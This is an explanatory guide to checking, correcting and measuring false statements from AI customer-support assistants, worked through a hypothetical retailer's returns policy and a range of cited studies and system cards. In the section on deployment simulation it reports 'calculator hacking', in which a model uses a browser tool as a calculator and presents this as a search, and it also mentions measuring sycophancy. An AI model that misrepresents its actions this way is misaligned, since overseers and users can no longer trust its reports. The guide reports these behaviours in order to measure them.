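If a second model checks the checker, the second model needs checking too, and so on. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, a mainly conceptual paper, argues that this chain has to end in a standard of correctness whose errors have a different origin from the tested model's, such as a measurement or the result of running a program. Another language model is external to the one under test but not independent of it, because their errors have common causes.

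A retailer can settle what is true more easily than a general fact-checker can, because it sets its own terms. The head of returns has the authority to say that the limit is 30 days, and the order record shows when the customer ordered. Whether gloves contain latex has to be settled outside the company, by the manufacturer's specification or a laboratory test. Human raters make mistakes too, but other people can check their labels against these sources and correct them.

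The test must also cover every step between the judge's verdict and the action that follows. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge that Zhang and colleagues studied wrote a note about a suspected fault in 125. Most of these notes were about the customer's basket or the confirmation of an order. The judge's scoring form had no category for such faults, so the judge filed nearly all of them under "brand voice". The gate passed all 220 conversations because nobody had connected it to the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the assistant stopped responding or broke a fixed rule.

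The retailer can guard against such a fault by regularly running a few answers it knows are false, such as "60 days" for an October order, through a copy of the complete system. If the system fails this test, staff should stop relying on the checker until they find the cause. Passing doesn't establish the detection rate, because planted errors are often easier to catch than natural ones.

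## Acting before the customer reads the answer

A checker's flag protects the customer only if the program acts on it before the answer appears. Suppose the retailer's checker has flagged "You can return the headphones within 60 days and we refund the shipping". The customer ordered on 5 October 2026, so she has only 30 days and pays the postage herself. The retailer could respond in six ways.

| Action | What she reads | Main drawback |
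|---|---|---|
| Block the reply | "Sorry, I can't answer that here." | She also loses anything the reply got right |
| Remove the flagged claims | Nothing, because both claims failed | It corrects no false belief she already holds |
| Rewrite from the source | "You can return the headphones within 30 days of ordering, and you pay the postage." | The rewrite may contain a new error |
| Quote the source | "Change-of-mind returns: 30 days from the order date, for orders from 1 October 2026." | The passage may answer only part of her question |
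| Admit not knowing | "I can't confirm the return period for your order." | She has to look elsewhere |
| Hand off to a person | "A colleague will reply today." | She waits, and the retailer pays for staff time |

Removing a false claim from a reply isn't enough when the customer already believes it. If she writes, "I know I have 60 days, but where do I send it?", and the program only deletes "You have 60 days" from the reply and leaves the address, she'll still believe she has 60 days. The reply also has to state the correct period.

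The right action therefore depends on the kind of claim.

| Kind of claim | What to do when the checker flags it |
|---|---|
| Health, safety or legal advice | Block the reply and hand off |
| Damaging claims about a named person or business | Block the reply and decline to discuss the subject |
| Prices and contract terms | Quote the approved wording, or hand off if no rule covers the question |
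| Facts about a customer's account | Read the record again and insert the value, or admit that the system is unavailable |
| General information | Remove the claim, or let it through if little depends on it |

Quoting works well for contract terms because the retailer's lawyer has already approved the wording, and a program can copy it without using a model. Rewritten text reads better, but the retailer should allow it only if it passes the same check.

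### Deleting, quoting and rewriting compared

In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) compared three of these actions on 916 RAGTruth answers that a detector had flagged. A model scored each claim against the source, and claims with less than a 50% probability of support were repaired. The first version deleted them all. The second replaced each claim with the most similar piece of source text, or deleted the claim if the replacement failed a check. The third had a model rewrite each claim, and fell back on quoting the source and then on deleting the claim. The check rejected any replacement with numbers, dates or names that weren't in the source.

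In one example, an answer included the claim that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but only the 15 years appeared in the source. Deleting the claim removed both details, while rewriting it as "She could face 15 years in prison" kept the supported one.

| | Unchanged | Deletion | Quotation | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 100% | 62% | 72% | 79% |
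| Answers still faulty, according to a Llama model | 91% | 65% | 69% | 71% |

Two other model judges ranked the actions in the same order, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Deletion reduced the share of faulty answers by 39 percentage points according to one judge and by 4 according to another. The judges also flagged faults in most of the answers that people had marked as clean.

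This measure favours deletion, since an empty answer contains no false claims. But keeping more text doesn't always make an answer better. In one case, quotation replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambience with a sentence about its menu, which counted as retained content. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not measure whether readers found the repaired answers useful.

The system also edited 83.5% of the 176 answers that people had marked as error-free. Only about 40% of the claims it flagged overlapped with errors that people had marked, so a retailer with a similar checker would mostly be changing sentences that needed no repair.

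### How automatic rewriting works

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, described an early system that researches a finished text and then revises it:

1. A language model turns the text into questions. For a passage claiming that people's nostrils take turns every 45 minutes, one question is how often they switch.
2. A web search finds pages for each question, and a ranking model picks the most relevant passage.
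3. The language model decides whether the text and the passage give the same answer to the question.
4. If they don't, the model identifies the wrong words and changes as little as possible. Here it replaces "45 minutes" with "2 hours". The program rejects very large edits.

RARR raised the share of sentences in one model's answers to factual questions that the evidence fully supported from 35% to 43%, and 90% of the revised texts kept their original intent. An older editing system reached 48% but kept the intent of only 16% of the texts, often because it cut a passage down to one sentence. RARR left many unsupported sentences in place because it tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence. A retailer should instead remove claims about prices and terms when it finds no evidence for them.

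Microsoft sells a similar function to companies that build assistants. It announced a preview on its blog in September 2024 (katelynrothney, 2024, *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations*), and the product's documentation, *Groundedness detection*, still labels correction a preview. When the detector finds an unsupported sentence, it sends a request to a language model, which compares the sentence with the operator's document. According to Microsoft, the model rewrites the sentence if the document contains related material, and otherwise the system may remove it. The Decoder reports that Microsoft warns that correction improves agreement with the documents but does not guarantee accuracy.

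In one of the documentation's examples, a customer asks for the current interest rate and the assistant answers 5%. The source reads, "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The corrected answer is "The interest rate is 4.5%", without the date. That matches the source's number but may be false by the time the customer asks. Dropping the date from the invented retailer's policy would similarly turn "30 days for orders from 1 October" into "30 days", which is wrong for a customer who ordered in September.

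### When the correction is the error

A rewriting program can make a true statement false if it relies on an irrelevant or outdated source. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a text correctly stated that a television series aired on NBC from 1988. RARR found a page advertising the series on MeTV, a channel that showed repeats, and changed NBC to MeTV. The retailer's checker could similarly change a correct 30 days to 60 if it used a forgotten leaflet.

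Changing one fact can also leave a conclusion that no longer follows. RARR corrected the number of Homer Simpson's fingers from five to four but left the statement that he could count to five on one hand. If the retailer's assistant writes, "You have 60 days, so you can decide at the end of November", changing only 60 to 30 leaves the advice about the end of November in place, although the customer's time runs out on 4 November.

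*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) measured how often correction does harm. GPT-5.4 answered 160 heart-medicine questions from memory. A smaller model checked each claim against European guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the rejected claims, up to three times. The researchers ran every question three times with each of four search set-ups, which produced 1,920 final answers. They then audited every claim the checker had rejected in the first round, and a doctor confirmed their judgment on the claims they found false.

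Of the 606 rejected claims, only 284 were false. The checker was wrong about 235, and the rest mostly reflected other sources or other versions of the guidelines. At the end, 49 of the claims that the checker still rejected were false, and correction had introduced 17 of these errors, typically because the checker rejected a correct claim and the rewriting model changed it. The checker usually rejected nothing by the end, but sometimes only because the rewriting model had made a claim vaguer.

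Masimov and colleagues report genuine errors in 1.7% of final answers, which they describe as a reduction of roughly an order of magnitude. That figure counts only errors in claims that the checker still rejected. A doctor reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found five wrong. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 of 14,274. This is roughly one wrong claim for every four answers, although the margin of error is wide. Correction clearly removed many errors, but the 1.7% figure underestimates the share of answers that were still wrong.

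The retailer can avoid much of this risk by limiting what a model may rewrite. A program can insert the return period from the database, and the checker can then recheck the whole reply, including any conclusions drawn from the old number. If the reply fails a second time, the retailer should quote the policy or hand off the conversation instead of rewriting the reply until it passes.

### Answers that appear as the model writes them

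Many assistants display each word as soon as the model produces it, so that the customer doesn't have to wait at an empty screen. But she may then read "60 days" before any checker has received the complete sentence.

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model produces between the start of an error and the alarm. When the best detectors caught an error in a RAGTruth answer, they raised the alarm 11 to 13 tokens after it began, about the length of a short sentence, but they caught fewer than a third of the errors. Counting missed errors, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens. The detectors also raised an average of one false alarm per 100 error-free tokens. A typical answer was about 120 tokens long, so an operator that stopped every answer at an alarm would interrupt many error-free ones.

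Amazon offers an asynchronous mode that displays text immediately and checks it in the background. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that customers may see inappropriate content until the scan finishes, after which the system blocks the rest. This mode is a poor choice for answers about return periods, because the harmful part is only two words long and the customer will have read it before the system blocks anything. It might be acceptable for a long text that gradually becomes offensive.

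Checking one sentence at a time is a compromise. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) held each piece of text in a hidden buffer until a small model approved it, while the main model continued writing. Each check took 36 milliseconds, so pausing the main model to check all 16 pieces of an average answer would have added 576 milliseconds. At most of the writing speeds tested, checking while the main model wrote added only 36 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues calculated these delays by replaying stored answers. Their small model checks for harmful content, not false statements.

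Checks against documents are slower. Suppose the retailer's model writes 40 tokens a second, so each ten-token piece takes a quarter of a second. A checker that needs 0.3 seconds per piece would finish a 16-piece answer about one second after the model finished writing it. A checker that needs two seconds per piece would finish about 28 seconds after the model, unless the program ran several checks at once.

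It is better for the program to cut the text at full stops than after a fixed number of characters. By default, Amazon's system checks after every 50 characters, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). In the reply about the headphones, the first 50 characters end just after "60 days and", before the promise about shipping. Even if it cuts at full stops, the program can't withdraw a sentence it has already released, and it can't tell whether the answer has left out the cost of postage until the answer is complete.

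For prices and terms, the retailer should therefore hold back the whole reply until it has been checked. Support answers are usually short enough for this. At 80 tokens a second, a model writes a 160-token answer in two seconds, and a 0.3-second check brings the wait to 2.3 seconds. The retailer can show a message such as "Checking our returns policy" during the wait. General advice, such as how to clean suede, can appear sentence by sentence.

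### A fast check for everything and a slow one for suspects

An operator can shorten the average wait by sending only doubtful answers to its best checker. Suppose a fast check flags 95% of false answers and 20% of sound ones. A slower, better check of the flagged answers then confirms 90% of the false ones and clears 90% of the sound ones. The table applies these invented rates to the retailer's 100,000 weekly answers, of which 2,000 are false.

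| | False answers | Sound answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to the slow check | 1,900 | 19,600 |
| Still flagged afterwards | 1,710 | 1,960 |

If the fast check takes 0.3 seconds and the slow one takes two seconds, the average delay is about 0.7 seconds, although customers whose answers need both checks wait 2.3 seconds. The weakness is that the slow check is never run on the 100 false answers that the fast one cleared.

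*Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system for the support assistant used by couriers at DoorDash, a delivery company. The company first tried using only a more sophisticated checker but found it too slow and expensive. It then built a cheaper check that measures how closely an answer resembles passages in the company's help articles. Only answers that fail this check go to a language model, which checks whether they are supported by the articles, fit the conversation and follow company policy. Because retries add delay, the company recommends passing problem cases to human agents.

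Jia and colleagues report that this system cut hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%. The company measured this itself and gives no starting rate, sample size or definition of a hallucination. The 90% cut could be from 10% of answers to 1%, or from 1% to 0.1%. The fast check would also worry a retailer, since "returns within 60 days" is similar enough to "returns within 30 days" that the check could treat them as a match. The invented retailer should have its fast check compare numbers and dates exactly.

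*A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, January 2026) describes a DoorDash support assistant that misread fields and suggested policies that did not exist. The engineers suspected that it was receiving too much raw data, so they gave it a structured summary of each case. They tested dozens of versions on simulated customers, using a model judge they had adjusted to match human verdicts. The final version reduced hallucinations in the simulations by 90%, which is a different measure from DoorDash's other 90% figure. The company found that the improvement carried over to real conversations.

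DoorDash did all the measuring itself and published no error rates for real conversations. The test scenarios came from earlier failures, so the 90% figure doesn't describe ordinary questions. Still, a checker can be useful for more than blocking answers. Here, checking outputs helped the engineers find and repair a problem with the input.

The company has also published timings for its two-stage filter for abusive chat messages. The first stage answers within 300 milliseconds, and messages that need the second take up to three seconds (InfoQ, 2026). These timings show that staged checking can work at scale, but finding a threat in a message is easier than checking a promise against a returns policy.

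### What caution costs

Răduță and colleagues argue that in regulated work, declining to answer is almost always cheaper than giving a confident wrong answer. That is plausible when a bank customer asks about the deadline for disputing a payment, but it isn't true of every question a shop's assistant gets. By the retailer's earlier estimates, a false opening time costs 80 cents on average and a needless refusal costs €2.

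A refusal can also cause the harm it was supposed to prevent. If a customer asks about her headphones on day 30 and a colleague replies on day 31, she has missed the deadline. The retailer should treat the time of her question as the time of her request.

Staff time limits how many answers the retailer can hand off. If each handoff takes five minutes, handing off all 3,670 answers that the two-stage check flags would take about 306 hours a week, the work of nearly eight full-time employees. Staff would spend more than half of that time on answers that were already right. Handing off all 350 weekly answers about health, safety, legal rights, named people and other businesses would take only 29 hours.

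How much review an assistant needs depends on more than its accuracy. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of medical records. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, but to reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed them to review 29.6%. A system needs less review when the cases it is least sure of are the ones it gets wrong. These percentages won't apply to a shop, but a retailer choosing between two assistants should compare the amount of review each needs as well as their error rates.

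Disagreement between checkers may help staff choose what to read. In Masimov and colleagues' test, the doctor found errors in 3 of the 11 accepted claims that a second model disputed, but in only 2 of the other 89. The numbers are small, but the difference is large enough for the retailer to try the same approach on its own answers.

### Whether a warning label changes what customers believe

A line such as "AI can make mistakes" costs almost nothing to add and delays nobody, but if it appears under every answer, it can't help a customer tell a false answer from a sound one. A warning only on answers that the two-stage check flagged would be more informative, since about 47% of those are false, compared with 2% of all answers at the retailer's hypothetical error rate. If the retailer already doubts an answer about a contract term, it should quote the policy instead of asking the customer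 to investigate.

A general warning might still make people more careful, so the retailer should test it. It could recruit 2,000 volunteers, show them all the same practice chat, and show the warning label to a random half. Some replies would be true and others would wrongly promise 60 days for returns. The volunteers would then state how long they had to return the goods, and the retailer would record whether they opened the returns page. Afterwards it would tell them the correct rule.

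Suppose 80% of people who didn't see the label believe the false figure of 60 days, compared with 78% of those who did. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 percentage points, so the label may have had no effect. A larger fall would be an improvement only if people still believed the true replies. If belief in true and false replies fell equally, the label would have made people distrust the assistant without helping them recognise its mistakes.

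## Measuring false statements in live traffic

Some false answers will get past every check. To estimate how many, the hypothetical retailer has to read a sample of the answers its assistant gave to real customers, because prepared test questions cover only what their writers thought of.

It also has to decide which rate to measure. In the earlier example, 2% of the model's answers were false before checking. Among the answers that passed the checker and reached customers without human intervention, 0.4% were false. The arithmetic below uses the 2% rate.

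### How many answers to read

In a random sample, every answer has the same chance of selection. A program can give each of the week's 100,000 answers a random number and select the 3,000 answers with the lowest numbers. Reading the first 3,000 on Monday morning is easier, but they may not represent the whole week, since Monday's customers may mostly be asking about weekend deliveries. Reading whole conversations is also easier, but answers in the same conversation tend to share errors, so 3,000 answers from 600 conversations give a less precise estimate of the rate of false statements than 3,000 drawn separately.

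The 95% margin of error depends on the rate *p* and the number of answers read, *n*:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If staff find 60 false answers among 3,000, the measured rate is 2% with a margin of half a percentage point, so the true rate is probably between 1.5% and 2.5%. Halving the margin requires reading four times as many answers. The margin hardly depends on the volume of traffic, so 3,000 answers would give nearly the same margin for a company that sends ten million a week.

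Noticing a change requires two samples, one from each period. If the rate moves from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number to read in each period is:

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constant 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, meaning that a single comparison would miss a change of that size one time in five. For a doubling from 2% to 4%, *n* is about 1,140.

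A retailer that finds no false answers in a random sample of 300 can't rule out a rate just under 1%, which could mean nearly 1,000 false answers a week. If 1% of answers were false, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, when a sample of *n* answers contains no false ones, the 95% upper limit on the rate of false answers is 3 ÷ *n*.

| Purpose | Answers to read | Time at one minute each |
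|---|---|---|
| Estimate a 2% rate to within half a point | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| Notice a doubling from 2% to 4% | 1,140 in each period | 19 hours per period |
| Show that the rate is below about 1%, if no errors turn up | 300 | 5 hours |
| Show that the rate is below about 0.1%, if no errors turn up | 3,000 | 50 hours |

A model judge can do part of this reading if the retailer corrects for the judge's own errors, as it does with the checker.

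Reading a random sample of answers works badly for rare errors. The assistant misstates the return period in one answer in a thousand, so reviewers would have to read about 23,500 answers from each time period being compared to notice that the rate had doubled. A program that checks every stated return period against the database would work better.

### Reading more of the serious answers

A random sample of 3,000 would include only about ten of the 350 weekly answers on health, safety, legal rights, named people and other businesses. The retailer can sort answers by kind before sampling and read a larger share of the serious ones. The table shows one week of this sampling, with invented results.

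| Kind of answer | Sent | Read | False | Estimated false in all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious subjects | 350 | 350 | 7 | 7 |
| Prices and terms | 25,000 | 1,500 | 45 | 750 |
| Accounts and orders | 45,000 | 800 | 12 | 675 |
| General | 29,650 | 350 | 7 | 593 |
| Total | 100,000 | 3,000 | 71 | 2,025 |

Dividing 71 by 3,000 gives 2.4%, which is too high because staff deliberately read more of the kinds that go wrong most often or do the most harm. The correct method scales each row to its share of the traffic before adding, which gives 2.0%.

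This design slightly widens the margin of error on the overall rate, from 0.5 points to 0.6, but narrows the margin for prices and terms from about 1.2 points to 0.9. Staff also see every serious answer that the sorting program recognised. A serious answer misfiled under "general" has only about a one in 85 chance of appearing in that row's sample.

### Why complaints cannot give a rate

Complaints and thumbs-down clicks are easy to collect, but they don't measure the error rate. Most people who read a false answer don't know that it is false, and some people object to true ones. For example, a customer who is correctly told that she has 30 days to return a purchase, not 60, may well click thumbs-down.

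Suppose that 1% of customers who receive a false answer flag it, and that 0.2% of those who receive a correct answer flag it because they dislike it. With 2,000 false answers and 98,000 correct ones, the retailer gets 20 flags on false answers and 196 on correct ones. The flag rate is about 0.2%, a tenth of the true error rate of 2%, and about nine in ten flags are on correct answers. If an unpopular new policy doubled the number of customers who flag correct answers, total flags would nearly double even if the number of false answers stayed the same.

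A correction formula can't fix this, because the retailer doesn't know the 1% or the 0.2%, and both can change from week to week. Complaints are still worth reading, because one complaint can reveal a kind of error nobody thought to look for. The retailer can then search for that kind of error and count it in a proper sample.

### Noticing drift

Drift is a change over time in questions, documents or model behaviour that alters the error rate. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, separates drift from random sampling variation. Suppose staff read 1,140 random answers a week and the long-run error rate is 2%. They should find about 23 false answers in a typical week, with a standard deviation of 4.7. The usual alarm limit is three standard deviations above the average, which here means 38 or more false answers.

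If the rate hasn't changed, this alarm will go off by chance in about one week in 500. If the rate doubles to 4%, the alarm has a nearly 90% chance of going off in the first week. But if the rate rises to 3%, which means 1,000 more false answers a week, the chance is only about 28% each week.

A cumulative chart is better at finding small, lasting changes because it adds up each week's excess. Each week staff add the number of false answers minus 28, which is about midway between the counts they expect at rates of 2% and 3%. They reset the total to zero whenever it turns negative. Three weeks with 33, 34 and 36 false answers would not set off an alarm on the first chart, but they bring the cumulative total to 5, then 11, then 19. If the retailer has set the limit at 12, it gets an alarm in the third week. It should choose that limit by simulating many weeks in which nothing changes.

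Both charts assume that staff check them once a week. To check every day, staff can use the betting tests described earlier. To bet that the rate of false answers has doubled from 2% to 4%, a program starts with a stake of €1. Each false answer in the random sample multiplies the stake by 4 ÷ 2, or 2, and each sound answer multiplies it by 96 ÷ 98, or about 0.98. If the rate is still 2%, the bet is fair, because 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (96 ÷ 98) = 1. If the rate has doubled, the stake reaches €20 after about 400 answers on average.

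The stake shrinks during a long period at the normal error rate, falling to a fifth of a cent after 1,000 answers with the expected 20 errors. To compensate, the program can stake a fresh €1 every week and track the total of all the stakes. With an alarm at €500, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 500 weeks, however often anyone checks the total. If the error rate doubles, the alarm goes off after roughly 800 answers, which is less than a week's reading.

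A change in the mix of questions can set off an alarm even if the assistant hasn't got worse. In the invented sample above, 3% of answers on prices and terms were false, compared with 1.5% of answers on accounts. If a Christmas sale increased the share of traffic about prices and terms from a quarter to half, the overall rate could rise from 2.0% to about 2.35% although no kind of answer had become less reliable. Staff should compare the rates for each kind of answer before they conclude that the model is at fault.

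### Events that call for a fresh sample

Charts react only after errors have accumulated. Some events make errors likely enough that the retailer should draw a new sample at once.

| Event | What to read |
|---|---|
| A policy changes | Answers on that subject, in the first days and again when the old rule runs out |
| The model, instructions or search settings change | A random sample of all answers, with the checker's own error rates measured again |
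| The shop adds products or enters a new country | Answers about the new products or to the new customers |
| A sale or holiday season begins | A larger sample of prices, exclusions and deadlines |
| The checker's flag rate jumps or falls | Answers it flagged and answers it passed |

For the return period, this means reading conversations in the first week of October 2026, when the 30-day rule took effect, and again from 30 November, when the 60-day period had ended for the last customers who had it. An unexplained fall in the flag rate deserves as much attention as a jump, because the cause may be a broken checker.

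### How OpenAI measures its models

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) included error rates on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a model. The models being tested could search the web. Another model, also with web access, picked out the factual claims in each answer and checked them for minor and major errors. The table gives OpenAI's results for the two new models and the two they replaced.

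| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

People who independently judged the same claims agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. That is some reason to trust the grader, but a 25% disagreement rate is large when the rate being measured is 4.5%. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute rates, as long as the grader makes similar mistakes on each model.

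These were still test answers to realistic prompts, but OpenAI also measured sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users, in live traffic. In the prepared test, gpt-5-main scored 64% lower than GPT-4o for sycophancy. In a random sample of answers from early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users, so the test slightly understated the drop.

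The figures OpenAI has published since then are harder to use. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), which announced a new default model for ChatGPT in May, reports 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than the previous model on prompts about medicine, law, finance and similar subjects. Like DoorDash's reports, it gives no starting rate. It also describes the new model's answers as shorter, and a model that makes fewer claims will make fewer false ones even if each claim is just as likely to be false.

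The same announcement reports 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI now uses this measure regularly. It takes flagged conversations with older models, removes identifying details and has the new model answer. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 on these conversations and was much less likely to repeat the error the user had flagged. In September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported substantially fewer errors again. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, each have a section on the measure.

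Flagged conversations make a good regression test, since a new model should not repeat mistakes that users have already caught. They can't give the rate of false statements, for the same reasons that a retailer's complaints can't, and OpenAI warns that error rates on them should be much higher than in production. Comparing models on these conversations also favours the new model, because users flagged them for an older model's mistakes and nobody has yet collected the questions that only the new model gets wrong.

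### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has also developed a way to estimate rates before release, called deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw a uniform random sample of users' messages from recent conversations, each with everything that came before it.
2. Discard the old model's reply and have the new model write one.
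3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Count each known kind with a fixed grader, and treat the result as a forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

The last step distinguishes the method from a benchmark because it lets anyone with access to the data check whether the forecast was right. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a test of the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000.

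Williams and colleagues found that in 13 cases where a behaviour's real rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12, and OpenAI's older tests with deliberately difficult prompts in 7. But for GPT-5.4 the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, because many rates barely changed. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, rather than from changes in what people asked.

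To forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave, OpenAI had it reply to conversations replayed from GPT-5.5. OpenAI predicted, for example, that 8.6 replies in 100,000 would break its rules on harassment. To check the set-up, it also replayed the conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and compared the results with that model's actual behaviour. The median error was a factor of 1.2. This tests how realistic the replay is, which is easier than forecasting a new model's behaviour. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method.

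Those rates concern disallowed content, such as harassment or sexual material, so a reader who takes them for rates of false statements will be far too optimistic. The card's second set of forecasts, for misaligned behaviour, has a median error of 1.5 and includes fabricated facts as a category. OpenAI describes the rate of fabricated facts as very low but adds that the grader for this category is less precise than others. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) had suggested that one cause of false positives was the software that removes identifying details from conversations. A retailer could have the same problem if redaction deletes an order date from a customer's message, because the assistant's correct reply about that date will then look invented to the grader.

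None of these forecasts describes support assistants. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts and traffic from other companies' products, which would include a retailer's conversations. But the retailer can use the same method. Before its vendor switches models, it could replay 3,000 random questions from the previous month and have staff label the new answers. The replay has to use the documents and order records as they stood when each customer wrote. Otherwise, the new model might correctly say that a refund has gone out, and the rater would mark the answer wrong because the refund hadn't gone out when the customer asked. The method also replays only one reply at a time, so it won't show how a customer would have reacted to the new answer.

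### Audits from outside

An outside evaluator usually can't sample live traffic. As OpenAI acknowledges, real conversations are private, so the company that built a model often holds the best evidence about it. OpenAI tested 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, as a substitute. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from the company's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to spot a large problem and often to tell which of two models is better, but too rough to certify a rate.

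Outside auditors can instead put chosen questions to the public product. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC have tested AI assistants this way with questions about the news. Such an audit doesn't depend on the developer's grader or on what the developer chooses to publish. But its error rate applies only to the questions asked. A high error rate on news is weak evidence of how an assistant handles a returns policy that it can look up.

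A 2026 test of Google's AI Overviews measured separately whether answers were correct and whether they could be verified, and a retailer can do the same in its own sampling. If 980 of 1,000 answers from the invented retailer's assistant are correct, but the linked page supports only 700 of them, the assistant is right 98% of the time, yet a customer who opens the link can confirm the answer only 70% of the time. A report that gives only the first figure leaves out the 280 correct answers that customers would have to take on trust. Whether that matters depends on the claim. Few people will check a branch's opening hours, but a customer about to spend €120 on boots might want to see the exclusions.

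The retailer could commission a small audit of its own, in which an outsider with test accounts and orders placed before and after 1 October asks 300 questions about returns and marks the answers against the approved policy. The audit would find faults that staff have stopped noticing, and the vendor couldn't tune the assistant to the questions in advance, though it wouldn't give the rate of false statements in live traffic either.

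### Reading a published error rate

A developer's own published figures can change within a day. OpenAI's announcement of its model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal benchmark. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that the rates changed to 2% and 9.4% on the day of publication, then returned to their original values by the next day. The change temporarily lowered Astra's rate from about a third of its predecessor's to about a fifth.

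OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact model version, set-up and run. That noise is as large as the 4.2% itself. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, noted that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. The margin of error on 4.2% would be about 1.8 percentage points with 500 items and 0.4 with 10,000. OpenAI also states that it reports the best score from any effort setting, and that its scores may differ from those of the ChatGPT people use.

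Four details determine what a published rate means.

The share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers that contain an error can change by different amounts. OpenAI found that, on flagged conversations, GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per answer. Suppose a model makes ten claims per answer, 10% of claims are wrong, and errors are independent. About 65% of its answers will contain an error. If a new model cuts the error rate to 7.7% but makes 13 claims per answer, about 65% of its answers will still contain an error.

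A model's measured error rate depends on the prompts and on whether it can search the web. In the GPT-5 card, gpt-5-thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong on realistic prompts with web search, but answered 40% of SimpleQA questions wrong without web access. A support assistant that can consult a returns page is closer to the first situation, and one whose search has failed is closer to the second.

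A grader that misses half of the errors halves the published error rate. A careful report therefore states how often people agreed with the grader, as the GPT-5 system card does, and preferably whether the grader more often misses false statements or flags true ones.

The GPT-5 system card reports that 4.5% of the model's claims contain a minor or major error and that 4.8% of its answers contain a major error. The two rates are close, even though the model makes between seven and eight claims per answer, because the rate per answer leaves out minor errors. If errors were independent, about 29% of answers would contain at least one error, minor or major.

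Advertised error rates can become a legal matter. Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sells AI software to hospitals, over claims about its products' accuracy. A company that advertises an error rate should be able to show how it arrived at the number.

Suppose a vendor offers the retailer an assistant that is "99.9% accurate". The retailer might take this to mean one false answer in a thousand. If the vendor measured accuracy per claim, and a typical answer contains ten claims, about one answer in a hundred contains an error. If the vendor's grader also missed half of the errors, the rate is one in fifty, or 2%, which is no better than the retailer's current assistant. Before signing, the retailer should ask for the number of answers tested, the source of the questions, the grader's instructions and the definition of an error. It should then read 300 answers from a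 trial on its own traffic. It would most likely find no false answers if the rate is one in a thousand, and about six if the rate is one in fifty.

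## Correcting a false statement after customers have seen it

Suppose the hypothetical retailer's checker missed the false reply about the headphones. The customer ordered them on 5 October 2026, and on 19 October the assistant promised her 60 days and free return shipping. She sends them back on 9 November, five days after her real deadline, and the returns desk refuses a refund. She complains and attaches a screenshot. The retailer now has eight things to do:

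1. Receive the report and confirm that the statement was false.
2. Stop the assistant from repeating it.
3. Find every conversation that contained it.
4. Trace the cause.
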